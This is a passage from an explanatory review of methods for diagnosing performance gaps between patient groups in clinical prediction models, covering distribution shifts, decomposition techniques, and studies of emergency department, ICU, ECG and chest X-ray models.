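Weighting on the wrong variable can produce two large, offsetting effects when there is no gap. In the covariate shift version, PPV is 50% in both groups, but an analyst who weighted on prevalence would report that prevalence lowers group B's PPV by 19 points and something else raises it by 19 points.

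Reweighting patients by the finding also raises group B's AUC from 0.71 to 0.80, the same as group A's, and reweighting by prevalence could not produce this increase.

With 1,500 patients in each group, the data would be enough to reject label shift. At 20% prevalence, the residual accuracy gap of 5.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 7.9 points if we treat the weights as fixed.

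### Why the groups must overlap

A hospital can't measure how well a model works for 90-year-olds in a group that contains none. It can compare P(Y | X) between two groups only for inputs that occur in both, and DISDE is not valid if the groups share no inputs.

Partial overlap makes the estimate less precise. Suppose that 95% of group A are under 60, 95% of group B are 60 or over, and each group has 1,000 patients. The shared distribution is then half young and half old. Half of the weight in group A falls on its 50 older patients, so its 1,000 patients give about the same precision as 190 equally weighted ones. The middle term, for P(Y | X), also describes a population that resembles neither group, so a small value would be weak evidence about the typical patient in either.

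The problem is worst when the inputs reveal a patient's group, as chest X-rays do with sex. Pfohl and colleagues work out what happens in this case. The best group-blind model predicts

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, A = a) × P(A = a | x)

where the sum runs over the groups. If the inputs x show that the patient is a woman, P(A = a | x) is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men, and the prediction is the one that suits women. A model that does not receive the patient's group then behaves like one that does.

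Controlling for the inputs can also seem to explain a gap, whatever its cause. Pfohl and colleagues control for them by weighting the whole population to resemble each group, as in their prevalence comparison. If the inputs reveal a patient's group, the weighted population consists almost entirely of the group it is being compared with, so the comparison shows almost no difference.

Their simulations include such a case. A single input had an average of −2 in one group and 2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups hardly overlapped. A higher value raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other, which is a drastic outcome shift. Controlling for the input still explained the performance gap. An analyst with a result like this should first check how well the classifier tells the groups apart, because if its AUC is close to 1, the result does not show whether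 patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups.

Removing information about the group from the inputs does not necessarily close the performance gap. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify land use in satellite images, using each model's internal features in place of X. Both lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer images. For the ordinary model, the two input terms accounted for the whole loss. The other model had been trained to learn features that made old and new images hard to tell apart, and 5.3 of its 7.0 lost points fell in the P(Y | X) term. After that training, the same features were related to land use differently in old and new images.

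### Which variable explains which gap

Pfohl and colleagues ask when an analyst can expect a given weighting to remove a gap. The variable V that the analyst controls for explains a gap if the groups perform equally once V has the same distribution in both. This is guaranteed for every metric based on scores and outcomes if {R, Y} ⊥ A | V, meaning that patients with the same V have the same joint distribution of scores R and outcomes Y in every group A.

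The table shows when the condition must hold. A "no" means it need not hold, since a gap in one metric can still close by coincidence.

| Difference between groups | Model | V = X (inputs) | V = Y (outcome) | V = R (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Group-blind, best possible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covariate shift | Group-blind, any other | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | Group-blind, any | No | Yes | No |
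| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | Group-blind, any | No | No | No |
| Covariate shift | Group-aware, best for each group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any other shift | Group-aware, best for each group | No | No | Yes |
| Any shift | Group-aware, any other | No | No | No |

Under covariate shift, patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups, and a group-blind model gives them the same score, so its performance does not differ between groups after controlling for the inputs. Under label shift, any group-blind model satisfies separation, meaning that its scores have the same distribution in both groups among patients with the same outcome Y, so controlling for Y removes the performance gap. Both arguments hold even if the model is inaccurate.

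The test on Y fails for a group-aware model because group membership affects the score directly. In the earlier label shift example, a group-aware model with a 40% threshold caught 80% of cases in group A and none in group B, and prevalence reweighting did not close that gap. The gap would not show up in accuracy. The model flags nobody in group B, so its accuracy there is 90%, and reweighting group B to 20% prevalence lowers this to 80%, the same as in group A. These tests should therefore use several metrics.

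Controlling for the score R tests sufficiency, but it does not help tell label shift from covariate shift. If a model's scores are the true risks for each group, it satisfies sufficiency, and any performance gap must come from the groups having different distributions of risk. For example, a group with many patients near 50% risk is harder to predict than a group with most patients near 2%. Differences in R therefore always explain the gap for a perfect group-aware model, under either kind of shift. Controlling for R also requires the groups' scores to overlap. In the label shift example, the group-aware model never gives patients from different groups the same score.

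For a group-blind model, Pfohl and colleagues use the difference that remains after controlling for X to test whether patients with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. The analyst can reject covariate shift if the difference's confidence interval excludes zero. An interval that includes zero may mean that covariate shift holds or that the group is too small to tell.

### Simulations and two census tasks

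Pfohl and colleagues simulated two groups with one input variable. In the label shift case, prevalence was 50% in one group and 10% in the other. They trained a group-blind model, a group-aware model and a separate model for each group, using 50,000 simulated people to train each model and 20,000 to test it.

The results matched the theory. For group-blind models, controlling for the input removed the gap in log loss only under covariate shift or when the input revealed the group, and controlling for the outcome removed it only under label shift. Knowing a patient's group improved log loss except where, in theory, it adds nothing. The shared weighting of Cai and colleagues gave largely the same results. However, almost any method would fit the data well with one input and 50,000 people, so the simulations don't show how the tests perform with hundreds of inputs and 50 deaths.

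They also applied the tests to real census data from California, where nobody knows the true cause of the gaps. One task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using data on about 950,000 people. The share who earned that much ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of white people. The other task was to predict whether a person with a low income has public health insurance, using data on about 730,000 people. The share with public insurance ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

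Differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for public coverage. Knowing a person's group improved the coverage predictions for nearly every group but improved the income predictions only slightly. Both results suggest that covariate shift fits the income task better than the coverage task, where people with the same recorded data seem to differ by group in how likely they are to have public insurance.

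Part of this contrast may come from the choice of inputs. The income model received each person's place of birth, which often reveals ethnicity. The coverage model received each person's recorded ancestry, but its birthplace input showed only whether the person was born in the United States. Inputs that reveal the group make any gap easier to explain, as in the simulation with almost no overlap.

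None of the shifts explains one result from the income task. The group-blind model was miscalibrated for the "Other" group, which combined Native American and Pacific Islander people and had only 8,910 members. Giving the model race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the model trained on all groups fitted this one poorly because the group made up so little of the data.

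### Averaging over orders of change

DISDE treats all the inputs as one cause. If an analyst wants to know how much of a gap comes from age and how much from diagnosis, the answer depends on the order in which they are changed. Order matters even with only two causes, the inputs and the risks. In the label shift version of the example, the accuracy gap is zero. If an analyst starts from group A and first changes the share of patients with the finding to group B's, the inputs contribute +2.6 points and the risks −2.6. If the risks are changed first, the inputs contribute +4.0 and the risks −4.0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives +3.3 for the inputs and −3.3 for the risks.

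Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extend this to many causes. They start with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, such as P(age) or P(vital signs | age). For every combination of factors, they estimate how the model would perform if only those factors changed from one population to the other, using weights from classifiers much like the one in DISDE. Each factor's share of the gap is its average effect over all the orders in which the factors could change. The shares add up to the whole gap, and a factor that is the same in both populations has a share of zero. Exact calculation slows as factors are added, since ten factors have 1,024 combinations.

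They tested this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on eICU patients from the Midwest and applied to patients from the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwest data to create a known shift. The Brier score worsened by 0.0366, of which they attributed 0.0108, or 29.5%, to age. When they retrained the model with a larger number of older patients from the Midwest, the loss of performance shrank by 36.6%. They used only 250 patients from the South, to imitate a hospital with little data. At the usual death rate in eICU, that is roughly two dozen deaths, so the shares for individual factors can't be very precise.

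The causal graph determines the possible causes, which affects the answer more than the averaging does. In the covariate shift version of group B, if the graph has an arrow from the finding to the outcome, the factors are P(X) and P(Y | X), and P(X) accounts for the whole 10-point gap. If the arrow points the other way, the factors are P(Y), the prevalence, and P(X | Y), the presentation of the disease. Prevalence then accounts for 2.4 points and presentation for 7.6.

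Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a model that predicts one number, Y, from another, X. Performance drops by the same amount whether the cause is a shift in X or a shift in Y. Like Jones and Glocker, they conclude that the cause generally can't be determined from the data alone.

Choosing a causal graph is easier when outcomes are recorded and only one factor differs between the patient groups. The analyst can check whether P(Y | X) or P(X | Y) is the same in both groups and choose the graph that gives the simpler explanation. If every factor differs, which is likely in hospital data, the graph has to come from medical knowledge. The method also assumes that every variable in the graph is recorded. An unrecorded cause, such as how severe an illness was on arrival, would show up as a difference in one of the recorded factors.

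*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, instead of a causal graph. For a model that approves loans, the causes might be changes in the share of applicants with a job or the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000. Anything the tree does not capture goes into a separate "unexplained" term, which averaged less than 6% of the total in 250 comparisons between US states and years.

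But the method explains a difference in average predictions, not in performance. It could help explain why APACHE's average predicted risk was higher for Black patients than for white patients, but not why its accuracy differed. Bewley and colleagues say it could be adapted to the average of any quantity, which would include each patient's error. The unexplained term would then combine differences in risk between patients with the same inputs and differences in inputs that the tree's questions don't capture, and the analyst wants to separate the two.

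### Gaps that come from a badly fitted model

All these methods take the model as given. The main objection is that explaining a gap by reweighting does not show that a better model would have the same gap. Pfohl and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. Under covariate shift, controlling for the inputs explains the gap for any group-blind model, even one that predicts poorly.

Suppose a hospital's model is right for 90% of patients under 80 but only 70% of patients over 80, because its training data included few older patients. A well-fitted model would be right for 85% of patients over 80. In group A, 40% of patients are over 80, compared with 10% in group B, but patients of the same age have the same risk in both groups.

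| | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 82.0% | 88.0% | 6.0 points |
| Well-fitted model | 88.0% | 89.5% | 1.5 points |

Weighting on age explains the whole 6-point gap for the current model, but a better model would remove 4.5 of those points. If an analyst correctly reported that age explains the gap, the hospital might wrongly conclude that it could not reduce the gap.

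Controlling for the score has the same weakness. Suppose a model gives accurate scores that distinguish between patients in group A, but gives every patient in group B that group's average risk of 10%. In both groups, 10% of patients who score 10% then have the outcome, so the model passes the test even though its scores are useless for deciding which patients in group B need help.

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) offer a way to separate poor fit from the limits of the data. They imagine training the same kind of model many times on different samples of patients and split each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance.

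Noise is the error that would remain even if the model made the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs. Bias is the extra error when the typical prediction, the majority vote of all the trained models, differs from the best one. Variance is the extra error when individual models differ from the majority vote. (For yes-or-no predictions, variance can also reduce the error, because if the majority is wrong about a patient, a model that disagrees with it is right.) The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in the three parts:

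gap = (noise_B − noise_A) + (bias_B − bias_A) + (variance_B − variance_A)

In the covariate shift example with the finding, the model makes the best possible prediction, so the whole 10-point gap is noise. In the example with older patients, 1.5 points of the gap are noise and 4.5 are bias or variance. Differences in prevalence and in the mix of patients change how predictable a group's outcomes are, so they mostly contribute to the noise part of the gap.

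More training data reduces variance, especially if it comes from the group with the higher variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Noise falls only if the hospital records new information. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without new information, except by making predictions worse for one of the groups, which they consider unacceptable in medicine.

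These parts are hard to measure. An analyst can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but estimating noise requires knowing how well the best possible model would do. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate noise in census data from 32,561 people, where a model predicting income made more errors for men than for women. One method put the noise between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, which would explain much of the gap. Another put it between 0.1% and 4.0% for men and between 0.1% and 2.7% for women. The two methods' ranges don't overlap for either group, so estimates like these can't settle how much of a gap is avoidable.

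A learning curve is more practical. The analyst trains the model on larger and larger samples and fits a curve to each group's error, of the form

error = a × n^(−b) + d

where n is the number of training patients and d is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In the income task, the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves implied that a gap of about 4 points would remain. The remainder could be noise or bias, and the curve can't tell which.

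Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, uses "bias" and "variance" in another sense. His method calculates the difference between prediction and outcome for each person, then looks for groups in which the average (bias) or spread (variance) of these differences is not the same. It can follow a characteristic like age without cutting it into bands, so it may find problems that a comparison of fixed groups would miss. But he interprets a larger spread as a sign that the model has learned less about a group, which doesn't follow when the outcome is yes or no. A patient with a true risk of 50% is harder to predict than one with a risk of 5%, even for a perfect model. In the covariate shift example, scores equal to the true risks give a variance of 0.118 in group A and 0.074 in group B.

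Chen and colleagues also applied their approach to a model that predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. The model had an AUC of 0.81. Error rates were lowest for Hispanic patients and much higher for Black patients, although similar shares of the two groups died (10.3% and 10.9%), so prevalence can't explain the gap. Error fell in every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps narrowed, which suggests that variance was part of the cause.

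They then looked for types of patient where the gaps were largest. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the five ethnic groups, and among cardiac patients from 5% to 20%. The smallest group had only about 570 patients, and only some of them had cancer, so chance probably accounts for part of this spread. Even so, a hospital that wanted to reduce the gaps would know which patients to start collecting more notes or measurements from.

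## What studies of clinical models have found

Researchers who try to explain performance gaps between real patient groups tend to use simpler methods than these decompositions. They correlate each group's performance with its outcome rate, resample the test data, or test separately whether the groups differ in their inputs, their outcome rates, and the risk for patients with the same inputs.

### Emergency visits in 26 groups

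*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) covers 418,000 emergency department visits by 201,000 patients at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. Patients could give their race broadly, for instance as "Asian", or more precisely, as "Chinese" or "Korean", which produced 26 detailed groups within four broad ones. Movva and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each of three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%), and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (about 3%). The models used 64 inputs, such as age, vital signs and earlier illnesses, but not race.

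In 9 of 12 comparisons, covering four metrics for each of three outcomes, performance varied more among the detailed groups within a broad group than among the four broad groups. Small groups give more scattered results by chance, but the pattern held when the researchers cut the broad groups down to a similar size. An analyst who reweights "Asian" patients to the prevalence of "white" patients is therefore using two averages, each taken over groups that differ considerably.

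Movva and colleagues then looked for the causes, starting with group size, because a model may fit a small group badly. Group size did not correlate significantly with any metric for admission, or for death and intensive care, but for return visits it correlated with the area under the precision-recall curve and the false positive rate.

Prevalence mattered much more. Across the 26 groups, its absolute rank correlations with the precision-recall area, the false positive rate and the false negative rate were between 0.56 and 0.88. AUC also differed between groups, but it did not track prevalence.

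The precision-recall area depends on prevalence, so the two error rates are more informative. Under label shift, a group-blind model has the same error rates in every group whatever the prevalence, so a strong correlation between prevalence and the error rates is evidence against label shift. Covariate shift would produce such a correlation. The hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than white patients as a whole, and the model had more false negatives and fewer false positives among Brazilian patients. The made-up group B with covariate shift showed the same pattern. Movva and colleagues write that the model under-predicts the risk of Brazilian patients. It may, but the same error rates can appear when every predicted risk is correct.

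The inputs also differed. The researchers compared how often each diagnosis code appeared in a detailed group and in the rest of its broad group, with a strict correction for the roughly 150,000 comparisons. Among Asian patients, Indian patients had more hypothyroidism than the rest, and Korean patients had more alcohol abuse. Russian patients had more heart failure than other white patients. Black patients who named a more specific origin had fewer illnesses than those who did not, perhaps because more of them were immigrants, who tend to be healthier.

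To test whether P(Y | X) differed between detailed groups, Movva and colleagues fitted two regressions in each broad group. The first gave every detailed group its own constant, and the second also gave every detailed group its own coefficient for each input. The second fitted significantly better in all four broad groups, both for admission and for death or intensive care, with p-values below one in a million.

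This comparison tests for pure label shift and pure covariate shift at once, though Movva and colleagues don't present it that way. Under label shift, the odds rule implies that the groups' models would differ only in their constants, and under covariate shift the constants would be equal too. If the groups need different coefficients, neither pure shift holds.

The p-values should be treated with some caution, though. If the true relation between an input and the log odds is curved, groups with different inputs can seem to need different coefficients even when patients with the same inputs have the same risk. The rarer outcome, death or intensive care, also has few events. Korean patients made 774 visits, of which about 46 would have ended in that outcome at the average rate, too few to estimate 64 coefficients reliably. With so few events, this kind of test tends to find differences too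 easily. Many patients also came more than once, so the visits aren't independent. The result for admission is more reliable because it has about seven times as many events.

One input whose relation to the outcome differed was the triage score, which nurses assign from 1 to 5 on arrival. In three of the four broad groups, the score's relation to death or intensive care depended on the patient's detailed group. That should not happen if nurses score every patient consistently by risk. Part of the difference in P(Y | X) may therefore arise from how staff record patient data, before any model uses it.

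### A gap that averaging over age hides

Averages can also hide a gap completely. *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (Kaur, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained on the records of 290,252 Stanford patients to predict heart failure within five years from an electrocardiogram. The network's AUC was between 0.77 and 0.79 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, so a comparison by race would have found almost no gap.

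Among patients aged 40 or under, however, AUC was 0.69 for Black patients and 0.80 to 0.82 for the other three groups. The confidence interval for young Black patients was 0.64 to 0.75, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even allowing for the many combinations of race and age examined.

Differences in prevalence can't explain this gap, since AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. They could explain the model's calibration error for Black patients, whose predicted risks were too low. Among Black patients, 23.3% developed heart failure, compared with 17.6% of all patients. Under pure label shift, a Black patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of about 26% because of that difference alone.

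Kaur and colleagues could not close the AUC gap by adding race, sex and age as inputs, by training a separate model for each racial group, or by training on equal numbers from each group. This suggests that the electrocardiograms of young Black patients carry less usable information about later heart failure, or that the hospital had too few of them to learn from. Kaur and colleagues cite studies that found harmless variations more often in Black patients, such as a flattened segment of the trace in young Black women. If healthy patients in one group have recordings that resemble those of sick patients in other groups, that is presentation shift among people without the outcome.

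### The dispute over underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on three large chest X-ray datasets and on a dataset pooled from several sources. They found that the classifiers consistently underdiagnosed under-served patients. They measured underdiagnosis by the false positive rate for the label "no finding", which is the share of patients with some disease whom the model labels healthy.

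Two critiques followed in the same journal. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the study's design could not show that the algorithms were at fault. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) objected that the comparison did not account for other differences between the groups. The journal also published the original team's reply.

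*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tests the objection raised in the first critique, whose three writers were also on the team. The paper points out that researchers had made their test data by splitting each dataset at random, so the test data had the same imbalances as the training data. In CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the Boston equivalent, they were on average two to five years younger, and 38% of their scans had "no finding", compared with 29% for white patients.

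The study used the same data and kind of model as the earlier work, with a single decision threshold set to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. New test sets were then drawn from the old ones, with replacement, so that the racial groups had equal size, similar ages and similar disease prevalence. The table shows the gap between Black and white patients, in percentage points, before and after this resampling. A positive number means a higher rate for Black patients.

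| Label and dataset | Metric | Original test set | Resampled test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | False positive rate | +3 | 0 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | False positive rate | +6 | +1 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | Sensitivity | −6 | −6 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | Sensitivity | −5 | −5 |

Resampling removed most of the gap for "no finding" but none of the sensitivity gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

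Glocker and colleagues describe their resampling as a correction for population and prevalence shifts, but prevalence alone can't change a false positive rate. The gap must have closed because the resampling changed which sick patients were in the test set. Age is the most obvious difference that could explain this. In the model's internal features, scans of younger patients lay close to the healthy ones, so a group whose sick patients were younger would have more false positives (sick patients classified as healthy). The mix of diseases may matter as well. Among MIMIC-CXR scans with any finding, 38% of white patients' scans and 27% of Black patients' scans showed an effusion. If an effusion is harder to mistake for a healthy chest than other findings are, and the resampling evened out this difference, that would also have helped close the gap.

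The confidence intervals after resampling are too narrow. In CheXpert, the interval for the share of Black patients' "no finding" scans that the model recognised was 80% to 88% on the original test set and 80% to 82% on the resampled one. Both intervals come from the same 312 scans. Resampling repeats those scans without adding information, so an interval calculated as if each copy were a new patient is several times too narrow. The "no finding" gaps may not have closed as exactly as the table suggests, though the direction of the change is the same in both datasets.

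The effusion results differ between the hospitals in a way that the sensitivity gap alone does not show. On the resampled CheXpert data, AUC for effusion was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients, so the model was slightly worse at separating Black patients with effusion from those without. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.89, but the model gave Black patients lower scores on average, whether or not they had an effusion, so it missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. That holds for CheXpert, but on MIMIC-CXR a lower threshold for Black patients would close most of the gap. Glocker and colleagues also warn that errors in the recorded diagnoses could contribute, which resampling cannot correct.

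Glocker and colleagues also swapped the training data. On the Stanford scans, a model trained in Boston showed nearly the same racial gaps as one trained at Stanford, and the two models' gaps were also similar on the Boston scans. They take this as a sign that the gaps come from the composition of the test sets. This is weaker evidence than the resampling, because Black patients were younger than white patients in both datasets and a model could learn the same patterns from either.

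The critics were therefore largely right about what caused the "no finding" gap between Black and white patients in these two datasets. But the gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported is real. In MIMIC-CXR, the model labelled 25% of sick Black patients' scans as healthy, compared with 19% for sick white patients, and reweighting the test set does not change the results those patients received. The resampling also compared patients only by race and sex, while the original claim also covered patients of low socioeconomic status.

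Newer models have since shown the same pattern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that the "no finding" false positive rate on MIMIC scans differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with higher false positive rates tended to have lower false negative rates. This suggests that the model's scores are higher overall in some groups than in others. If the model ranked patients worse in one group, both error rates would tend to rise there.

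### Whether the model uses race

An alternative explanation for such gaps is that the model recognises a patient's race from the X-ray and uses it as a shortcut. Researchers had tested this by freezing a disease model, replacing its last layer and training the new layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test and got an AUC of about 0.78 to 0.80. But they got almost the same result from a network trained only on everyday photographs, which can't have learned anything about race from X-rays, and a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. The test therefore shows that the images contain information about race, but not that the disease model relies on it.

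Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with different settings and different methods for reducing bias, and measured how well each model's features predicted age, race and sex. Models with more demographic information in their features had larger performance gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models predicting "no finding", and 0.71 for race in models predicting effusion.

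The two results are compatible because one model can contain demographic information without using it, and models that contain more of it can still have larger gaps on average. The correlation doesn't show that this information causes the gaps, since a training setting that makes a model worse for other reasons could increase both. If groups differ in age and illness, a model that learns to recognise illness will also learn features correlated with age.

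Yang and colleagues could shrink most gaps on data from the training hospital. For the "no finding" label, the models with the smallest gaps in error rates had the largest gaps in calibration, as expected from the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

### Moving to another hospital or unit

The smaller gaps often did not last when Yang and colleagues tested the models on other hospitals' scans. For 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, they correlated the models' gaps on the original data with their gaps on the new scans. The correlation was negative in five combinations, meaning that models with smaller gaps on the original data tended to have larger gaps on the new scans. It was weakly positive in three more. Overall AUC, by contrast, transferred well.

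They also split the change in a gap into the change for each group. A model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost the same false positive rate for men and women on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women. It had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and the difference between those increases accounts for the new gap, apart from rounding. This split is exact and easy to calculate, but it only shows which group was affected more and doesn't explain why, though prevalence alone can't be the reason.

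Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested how models perform when moved between hospitals, using eICU data on 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals after exclusions. They took the ten hospitals with the most stays, trained a logistic regression on 14 inputs at each one, and tested it at the others. The median AUC was 0.80, and the median calibration slope was 0.85, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. They also compared the false negative rate between minority patients (Black, Hispanic and Asian patients together) and everyone else. The median difference was 9 percentage points, with the higher rate among minority patients in some pairs of hospitals and among everyone else in others.

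Chance could explain a good part of that 9-point gap. Each test used 1,631 stays, which would include about 100 deaths at a typical death rate. Suppose 20 of those were minority patients and the model's true miss rate was 30% in both groups. Half of the measured gaps would still be about 8 points or more, because Singh and colleagues used the absolute difference between groups. When they pooled hospitals into four US regions and used 5,000 stays, the median gap fell to 4 points. With three times as many deaths, the same calculation gives about 4.5 points. They conclude that pooling doesn't remove the disparities, but their figures are close to what a model with no true gap would produce. The smallest minority group at any of the ten hospitals had 74 stays, with perhaps three to seven deaths.

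Singh and colleagues' search for causes is better supported. They used an algorithm to find a causal graph that is consistent with the data and allows for unrecorded causes. In the resulting graph, the hospital affected every input and the outcome, directly or through other variables. Race had a direct link to nine of the inputs, including four of the six vital signs and whether the patient came for planned surgery. Four of those nine also changed with the hospital. The relation between race and a patient's recorded data therefore varies between hospitals, and a gap measured at one hospital is a poor guide to the gap at another. The distance between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the loss of performance, since a small shift in an important input can do more harm than a large shift in less important ones.

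Performance gaps between patient groups may change even between units of the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues, whose skin model did much worse on older patients in Colombia, also predicted which intensive care patients in Boston would stay longer than three days. They trained a model on 17,641 patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units, and tested it on 10,442 patients from the two heart units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 percentage point in the general units to 2.7 in the heart units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both sets of units, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the heart units.

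The growth in the sex gap could be due to chance. Schrouff and colleagues tested the model in its original setting on a tenth of the general-unit patients, about 1,760 people. If accuracy was around 70%, the 1-point gap there had a margin of error of more than 4 points.

Schrouff and colleagues tested for each kind of shift separately, using weights to hold a variable's causes fixed. The heart units' patients were older and more often male (65% against 50%). Five of 30 long-term illnesses differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and so did the treatments. After accounting for age, sex, illnesses and treatments, the tests found no further difference in lab results, vital signs or the chance of a long stay. The researchers warn against concluding from these results that the shift is close to covariate shift, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there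 is none. The model also never received the reason for admission, which they regard as a main influence on all the other variables.

Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in those units but rose to 11.4 in the heart units.

### Testing the audits themselves

Nobody knows the true cause of a performance gap in hospital data, so none of these studies could check its explanation against it. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, therefore simulated 16 diseases with 12,000 patients each and built in the cause of the gap. In one setting, they raised certain inputs for a disadvantaged group after setting the outcomes, so the model overestimated those patients' risk. This is presentation shift, because patients with the same outcome then had different inputs depending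 on their group. The simulation also already contained differences in prevalence. In another setting, they put errors into the outcomes of uninsured patients. A third setting had neither problem.

One diagnostic replaces the suspect inputs with values typical of the better-off group and measures how far the predictions move. It also measures how far predictions differ from outcomes in the affected group. It then compares both measurements with those from a simulated population without the problem, and attributes the gap to the cause with the larger excess. It identified the correct cause in all 144 cases.

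The researchers then tested the diagnostic under conditions that violated its assumptions. It could return only one answer, so when both causes were present in every run, it attributed the gap to the model in 21 of 48 runs and to the outcome data in 27. When the researchers gave it the wrong inputs to examine, it never found the real cause. It reported no material gap in 36 of 48 runs and attributed a gap to the outcome data in the other 12, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

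Dividing a real performance gap between label shift and covariate shift is difficult because several factors may change at once and the recorded inputs may not include the real cause.

Roy and colleagues also measured how often an audit could detect a gap. A standard test would detect a true 5-point gap in error rates 73% of the time with 8,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000, but the median group in their test data had 308 patients. The racial gap averaged 27 points but was statistically significant in only 11 of 16 diseases, because the smallest racial group contained about nine patients with the outcome. A gap of 18.5 points between people with and without secure access to food was significant in all 16. The age gap of 11 points was never significant, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable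 gap beside every result, which would be useful in most of the studies above. Their numbers come from a simulation and don't estimate gaps in real patients.

An audit can also miss a problem because it compares the wrong groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses the data to choose the groups. Its "unfairness tree" sorts patients by each characteristic in turn. For age, it compares the share of all deaths that occurred up to a given age with the share of all predicted risk up to that age. If the ratio of deaths to predicted risk is the same at every age, the two shares rise together. The tree splits the patients on the characteristic with the largest gap between the shares, provided that a gap that large rarely appears in shuffled data, and then repeats the process within each part.

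The comparison uses shares, so it would not detect a model that overestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion. In eICU, APACHE over-predicted deaths in general, and over-predicted them more for Black patients. The tree could find only the second problem.

In simulations where the risk model had no fault, the tree split the patients about 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 patients and a large built-in calibration error, it split them in 94% of runs. Neher and Wolfson also applied the tree to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a clinical trial of the early 1990s. The models had similar AUCs, from 0.78 to 0.82, and generally good calibration overall. The tree showed that one of the most detailed models underestimated risk in a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had a prolonged time to treatment relief and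 no earlier cardiovascular disease. The same model overestimated risk in a group of 5,993 American patients without certain signs of severe disease.

Most of the groups were defined by three or more characteristics, and nobody would have listed these groups in advance. Some of the detailed models used those characteristics as inputs, so their errors are more likely to come from poor fit than from missing information, particularly since Neher and Wolfson trained the models on only a fifth of the patients. The simplest models, which used only age and a measure of heart failure, tended to have the largest errors.

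### Why pure shifts are rare

Movva and colleagues used regressions to reject both label shift and covariate shift, and the hospital and skin studies found that several parts of the data changed at once. There are good medical reasons to expect this. If one group is older, it will usually have a higher prevalence and different inputs. Its patients with the outcome will also be older than those in the other group, which rules out label shift whenever age is an input. Covariate shift could still hold, but only if the record contains everything that affects risk and differs between the groups. The Boston records lacked the reason for admission, and the triage score meant different things for different patients.

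Some of the evidence for mixed shifts also reflects sample size. Two patient groups almost never have exactly the same P(X | Y) or P(Y | X), so a test on 400,000 visits will reject almost any pure shift, while a test on 50 deaths will reject almost none. A p-value of one in a million doesn't measure whether the departure from label shift changes sensitivity by half a percentage point or by ten.

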